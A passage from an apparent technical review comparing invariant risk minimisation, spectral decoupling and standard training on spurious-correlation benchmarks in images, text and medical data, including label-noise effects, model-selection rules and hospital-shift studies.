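| PACS | texture | 70.0 | 68.9 |

The gains of 19 to 23 points are all on artificial images. Of the other datasets, CelebA is the most informative, because Zhang and colleagues varied the link between smiling and hair colour between environments, as IRM requires. But ERM's accuracy varied by only 11 points between the test environments, so it was not relying heavily on hair colour and IRM had little to correct.

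IRM's accuracy also depends on network size. The usual network for Colored MNIST has 390 units in its middle layer, and nearly all the versions of IRM lost accuracy when Zhang and colleagues made that layer larger.

### Label noise

In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show that such label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features and may be one of the conditions under which IRM has an advantage.

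They study a linear classifier with so many inputs that it can memorise any training example. Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and every memorised example makes the weights larger. Suppose that the reliable feature always matches the true label, that the spurious feature matches it with probability γ, and that a share η of the n labels is then flipped. A classifier that uses the reliable feature must memorise only the flipped labels, or n·η examples. One that uses the spurious feature must memorise

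n·[(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γ·η]

examples. The difference between them is

n·(1 − γ)·(1 − 2η)

With 1,000 examples, γ = 0.9 and no noise, the spurious feature leaves 100 examples to memorise and the reliable feature leaves none. With 25% noise they leave 300 and 250, so the reliable feature's advantage falls from 100 examples to 50. If the reliable feature also needs larger weights than the spurious one, this smaller advantage may no longer offset them, and ERM will then use the spurious feature instead.

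Qiao and Low find that IRM, V-REx and Group DRO tend to memorise fewer wrong labels, and that this helps on synthetic data with strong spurious correlations. But when they added label noise to real datasets, they found no clear evidence that these methods beat ERM. They conjecture that spurious correlations harm ERM less in practice than in constructed examples. Pretraining may be part of the reason, since it gives networks useful features before they are trained on the new task.

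### Can a better selection rule help?

Researchers still avoid the selection problem on Colored MNIST by using the test environment. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) does this, but uses training environments for Office-Home.

On real data, accuracy usually drops less when methods are tuned without the test environment. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025) compared 16 methods for recognising physical activities from body sensors, though neither IRM nor SD was among them. Selecting models with test data raised accuracy by nearly 2 points, about the same gain as in DomainBed, and left the ranking of the methods largely unchanged.

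The loss can still be large compared with a method's gain. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) looked only at when to stop training. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy in the training environments kept about 53% of the improvement over ERM available at the best stopping point in one kind of test, and about 26% in the other. With this rule, one network finished 1.0 point below ERM, although it had been 2.8 points above at its best.

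Attempts to design a better rule have had little success so far. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) tested a criterion that considers the training environments separately instead of pooling them, and then a reweighted version. Neither gave a consistent gain on PACS or a collection of product reviews.

More varied training data can make the choice of rule less important. When DomainBed's training data included the environment with reversed colours, ERM scored about 73% on Colored MNIST with training-environment selection and no penalty.

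## Do the gains carry over to text and medical images?

IRM's large gains on images came from datasets with artificial shortcuts. Text makes it easier to compare artificial and natural shortcuts, because researchers can either add a shortcut to real sentences or sort real sentences by a bias they already contain.

### Shortcuts added to text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues compared IRM with ERM on three collections of text: helpful and unhelpful book reviews, news articles on four topics, and plots of thrillers and romances. Each has about 88,000 to 128,000 texts, split equally among the classes. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turned each text into 768 numbers. The researchers left DistilBERT unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers.

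They created spurious correlations in three ways, each with two constructed training environments:

- Label-generated: they inserted a word throughout the text, such as "pine" for one genre and "ash" for the other. The word matched the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Confounding: a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word gave the wrong value of this variable in 1% of texts in one environment and 10% in the other.
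- Selection: they inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing property went with the label 70% or 90% of the time. Most romances had long plot descriptions, for example, and most thrillers had short ones.

In the test data, they reversed the shortcut completely. The accuracies, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Shortcut | Reviews, ERM (%) | Reviews, IRM (%) | News, ERM (%) | News, IRM (%) | Plots, ERM (%) | Plots, IRM (%) |
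|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 | 67.2 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 | 63.8 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 | 72.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. The standard deviations were at most 3.2 points, so the choice of seed can't explain these gains. On texts where the shortcut still worked, IRM lost 2 to 12 points. The classes are equally common, so the gains are on rare groups rather than infrequent classes.

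Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight, λ = 100, by accuracy on data with the reversed shortcut. Their tuning runs also conflict with their main results for confounding. In those runs, ERM beat the best IRM setting by about 1 to 3 points on each of the three datasets. They do not explain the difference, so the confounding results are the least certain.

### How much the labels matter

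For the label-generated shortcut, the researchers also gave 20% of the training texts a wrong label, to keep the real content from dominating. The tuning runs show how much this affects the comparison. With λ = 100, the accuracies on reversed shortcuts were:

| Wrong labels (%) | Reviews, ERM (%) | Reviews, IRM (%) | News, ERM (%) | News, IRM (%) | Plots, ERM (%) | Plots, IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
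| 0 | 41.2 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 73.3 | 51.6 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 24.8 | 67.1 | 64.5 | 78.2 | 35.0 | 71.6 |
| 25 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 30.9 | 80.5 | 7.5 | 73.8 |

With correct labels, ERM scored 7 points higher than IRM on news. Wrong labels lowered ERM's score a lot but hardly changed IRM's, which fits Qiao and Low's argument that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features.

An earlier study kept the correct labels and found a much smaller gain. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested IRM on natural language inference, the MultiNLI task of deciding how two sentences relate. They began with a single-letter puzzle in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When they reversed the shortcut, IRM got every answer right and ERM got every answer wrong.

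They then used SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 real sentence pairs, and put a marker in front of the second sentence of each pair. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. This time they trained all of BERT, a larger language model, and did not add wrong labels. The reference model in the last column was trained without the markers.

| How often the marker matches the label in the test | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | Reference (%) |
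|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| 33% | 85.2 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| 0% | 79.2 | 83.5 | 88.9 |

When every marker was wrong, IRM scored 4.3 points higher than ERM, well above the standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.7 points, but it closed less than half the gap to the reference. ERM had less room for improvement because the sentences themselves predicted the label better than the marker did. The two studies also differ in whether they trained the whole language model, so label noise may not be the only reason for the difference.

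### When the penalty overshoots

The inserted words were unrelated to the task, but real shortcuts often carry meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues tested such a shortcut in film reviews. In 5% of the reviews, they replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, mostly in negative ones. The name matched the review's sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

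To measure reliance on the names, they then put the misleading actor into test reviews and recorded how far accuracy fell:

| Training | Overall accuracy (%) | Fall in negative reviews (points) | Fall in positive reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

At λ = 100, Adam Sandler's name made positive reviews easier to classify, although in training it had appeared mostly in negative ones. The average fall across the two classes is only 4.9 points, which understates the classifier's sensitivity to the names. The best overall accuracy, at λ = 10, was only 0.6 points above ERM's, about the size of the standard deviations.

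### Biases that were already there

Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession. Bias in Bios is a collection of 397,000 short biographies in which some professions are mostly male and others mostly female. The researchers took ten pairs of professions, such as physicians and nurses, and selected biographies so that gender matched the usual pattern 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. The test set contained only people who break the pattern.

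IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 83.6% for physicians and nurses, and from 8.4% to 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals, which is still worse than guessing. For DJs and paralegals, the gain of 6.6 points had a standard deviation of 13.2, so it may be due to chance.

The correlation was natural, but the researchers constructed the environments and again gave a quarter of the training examples the wrong label. They explain that a profession's vocabulary would otherwise be a much stronger clue than gender. In a single run with six professions, ERM was right 70.6% of the time even with the gender pattern reversed, which leaves IRM much less to correct.

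Dranker and colleagues studied two natural biases in sentence pairs. The second sentence alone often predicts the label, for instance when it contains a negation, and sentences with many words in common are usually labelled as following from each other. To build environments, the researchers first trained a model on only the biased feature. They sorted the pairs by whether this model was confidently right, confidently wrong or unsure, then mixed them so that the bias predicted the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

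The results were as follows, with accuracy for the first bias and macro F1 for the second:

| Bias | Test pairs | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence alone | bias points to the right answer | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| Second sentence alone | bias points to the wrong answer | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Shared words | bias points to the right answer | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Shared words | bias points to the wrong answer | 62.7 | 64.1 |

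IRM gained 2.5 and 1.5 points on misleading pairs, but its standard deviations there are 2.3 and 3.9 points, so neither gain is convincing. It also lost 1.5 to 2 points on pairs without a clear bias. Accuracy on misleading pairs may have a lower ceiling, because human annotators agreed less about such pairs in the data for the first bias.

Dranker and colleagues also examined the results on word overlap separately for each class. IRM did better on sentence pairs where one sentence follows from the other but they share few words. It did slightly worse on pairs that share many words but where neither sentence follows from the other. A model that answered "follows" more often would show both changes, so part of this small gain may come from a shifted decision threshold.

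They then tried two outside test sets that target similar biases. IRM matched ERM on one and did worse on the other. They suspect the biases in these test sets differ from the ones built into the training environments.

IRM was also less stable than ERM. With smaller training sets, some runs ended with near-chance accuracy even on the training data. A practitioner could detect these failures without test data, but would still have to repeat training. IRM did best when the training set was large and the bias was strong and affected most examples.

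### Prostate slides from another hospital

SD does not need environments, so a hospital can use it with only its own data. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) did this for prostate cancer in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*. They cut scanned tissue slides into small tiles and trained networks to tell cancerous tiles from benign ones.

The slides came from 30 patients at Helsinki University Hospital and gave 4.7 million tiles, 10% of them cancerous. Two scanners produced the images. The researchers trained on slides from one scanner and kept five patients for testing and four for choosing the settings. They added a later group of 60 Helsinki patients, with 13.1 million tiles, and a public collection of 5,655 tiles, 45% of them cancerous, from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands.

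SD beat ERM on all four test sets, and its advantage grew with distance from the training data:

- On Helsinki slides from the training scanner, accuracy rose by 0.35 points.
- On the other two Helsinki sets, one from the second scanner and one from the later patients, it rose by 1.0 and 3.6 points.
- On the Radboud slides, it rose by 9.5 points.

Each result is an average over five networks. The researchers balanced the measures between the classes where necessary, but they describe the gains on this test only as overall accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was on cancerous tiles.

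The Radboud slides differ from the Helsinki slides in how strongly the laboratory stained the tissue. When the researchers adjusted the Radboud colours to match, ERM gained 7.5 points, most of what SD had gained without the adjustment. SD seems to have made the networks less sensitive to staining. Since all the training slides came from one hospital, the networks could not have learned to use the hospital as a shortcut to the label.

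Pohjonen and colleagues also tuned SD more than ERM, trying six penalty weights for SD but using a fixed weight decay for ERM. Tuning weight decay had helped ERM considerably in the tests by Puli and colleagues, so a tuned ERM network might have come closer to SD's performance.

Targeting the stain directly is a strong alternative. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared 28 methods on MIDOG22, a collection of tumour images from several domains, holding out each domain in turn. ERM with random changes to the stain colours during training performed best. The next two methods had F1 scores of 75.7% and 75.2%, compared with 74.7% for plain ERM.

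### Blurred images and added squares

Pohjonen and colleagues ran two controlled experiments on the Helsinki slides. In the first, they sharpened or blurred the test images or weakened one of the two stains. SD beat ERM by up to 4.6 points with sharpening, 12.4 with heavy blurring and 8.5 with a weaker pink stain (eosin). It made no clear difference when they weakened the blue-purple stain (haematoxylin). These changes alter how a tile looks without linking any feature to its label.

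The second experiment did create such a link. The researchers added 16 small squares to 25% of the benign training tiles but only 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test they reversed the pattern, adding squares to every cancerous tile and to none of the benign ones. The benign figures below follow from the other two columns if both classes count equally:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Cancerous tiles (%) | Benign tiles (%) |
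|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.2 | 52.3 | 98.1 |
| SD | 83.7 | 71.5 | 95.9 |
| ERM, squares on every training tile | 87.5 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

Spectral decoupling raised accuracy by 8.5 points, with standard deviations of about 2 points, but the researchers tuned its settings directly on the test set. The simple penalty did not help. The gain required the version with four separate settings, and even small changes to those settings significantly reduced accuracy.

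As on CelebA, the chosen settings favour one class, here the cancerous one. If positive logits mean cancer, the loss for a single tile is lowest at a logit of about 6.0 for cancerous tiles and −1.0 for benign ones, so the midpoint is 2.5, far on the cancerous side of the usual threshold. Under the normal approximation used earlier for CelebA, moving ERM's threshold until benign accuracy fell to 95.9% would raise its accuracy on cancerous tiles to about 65%, a gain of about 13 points compared with SD's 19.

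### When the hospital gives away the diagnosis

Pohjonen and colleagues also trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their first training set had 9,171 images, with positive and negative patients from the same group of hospitals. For the second, they added 114,227 images of patients without COVID-19 from a single Spanish hospital. A network could then get most of the negative cases right by recognising that hospital. They tested networks trained on each set on images from other sources, covering more than 50 countries.

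The extra images hurt SD about as much as ERM. AUROC, the chance that a positive image scores higher than a negative one, fell by 0.065 for one method and 0.067 for the other. If SD prevented this shortcut, its AUROC should have fallen less than ERM's. The researchers conclude that SD was unable to prevent shortcut learning here.

It is less clear which method was better overall. The paper states that SD had significantly higher AUROC on both training sets, but its text gives the higher values (0.812 and 0.747) for ERM and the lower ones (0.778 and 0.711) for SD. The labels are probably swapped. The confidence intervals are about ±0.01, but they reflect the choice of test images, not variation between training runs.

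### IRM across hospitals and regions

Hospitals could also serve as environments for IRM. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They used the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States to predict who would die in hospital, training on three regions and testing on the South. For chest X-rays, they trained on two American collections and tested on a Spanish one. They tried ten random settings for each method and repeated the whole search five times.

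The table gives AUROC with its standard deviation. The last column shows results for networks trained on data from the test location, so it indicates what AUROC would be possible without a change of location.

| Task | ERM | IRM | Trained at the test location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.879 ± 0.015 | 0.870 ± 0.011 | 0.852 ± 0.009 |
| Eight labels on X-rays | 0.862 ± 0.007 | 0.857 ± 0.019 | 0.894 ± 0.006 |
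| Pneumonia on X-rays | 0.718 ± 0.053 | 0.711 ± 0.076 | 0.841 ± 0.022 |

For deaths, ERM performed no worse when moved to the South, so IRM had no gap to close. For pneumonia, there was a gap of 0.12, and IRM did not reduce it. Both classes are infrequent, with deaths among 11% of patients and pneumonia in 1% to 7% of X-rays. AUROC does not measure accuracy on these classes separately, but changing only the decision threshold does not affect AUROC.

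Other results on medical images are no more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues note that IRM trailed ERM by more than 10 points on tumour images in WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. *Learning Invariant Feature Representation to Improve Generalization across Chest X-ray Datasets* (Ghimire, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) used IRM Games, a variant of IRM, to detect pneumonia, but Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as marginal.

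They then added shortcuts to the intensive-care records. In one test, each record had an added feature that copied the outcome but was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the South. AUROC was 0.305 (standard deviation 0.048) for ERM and 0.347 (0.041) for IRM, both worse than guessing. Without the added feature, ERM scored 0.879.

Choosing the settings on a separate region, where the copy carried no information, raised ERM to 0.678 and IRM to 0.733. Giving ERM a suitable validation region therefore helped far more than replacing it with IRM. In a different test, the researchers distorted patients' recorded weight according to the outcome. With settings chosen on the training regions, IRM stayed within about 0.01 of ERM in all four versions of this test.

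### Natural correlations and constructed environments

IRM's largest gains on text came when a single shortcut was strong, its strength clearly differed between environments, and the researchers had weakened the real signal with wrong labels. The biographies show that the spurious correlation can occur naturally. The hospital data may lack environments that differ in the way IRM needs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real spurious correlations are also subtler and more numerous than the ones researchers add.

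One of their tests does not fit this pattern. They removed patients from the intensive-care records so that men died far more often than women in the training regions but less often than women in the South. The size of the gap also varied between the training regions. The shortcut was strong and the environments were constructed, yet IRM did no better than ERM, with an AUROC of 0.760 against 0.766. On X-rays with a similar link between gender and pneumonia, IRM scored 0.605 and ERM 0.640, a difference of about one standard deviation.

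A possible reason is that removing patients also changed how common death was. Given the death rates and the numbers of men and women, about 32%, 45% and 38% of the remaining patients died in the three training regions, compared with 17% in the South. Even a predictor that ignored gender would need a different baseline risk in each region, so IRM would penalise it too. Grunenwald and colleagues identified this problem for tasks where the label produces the features, and avoided it by keeping the classes equally common in every environment. Hospitals rarely have identical rates of disease, so IRM may penalise reliable medical signs along with spurious ones.
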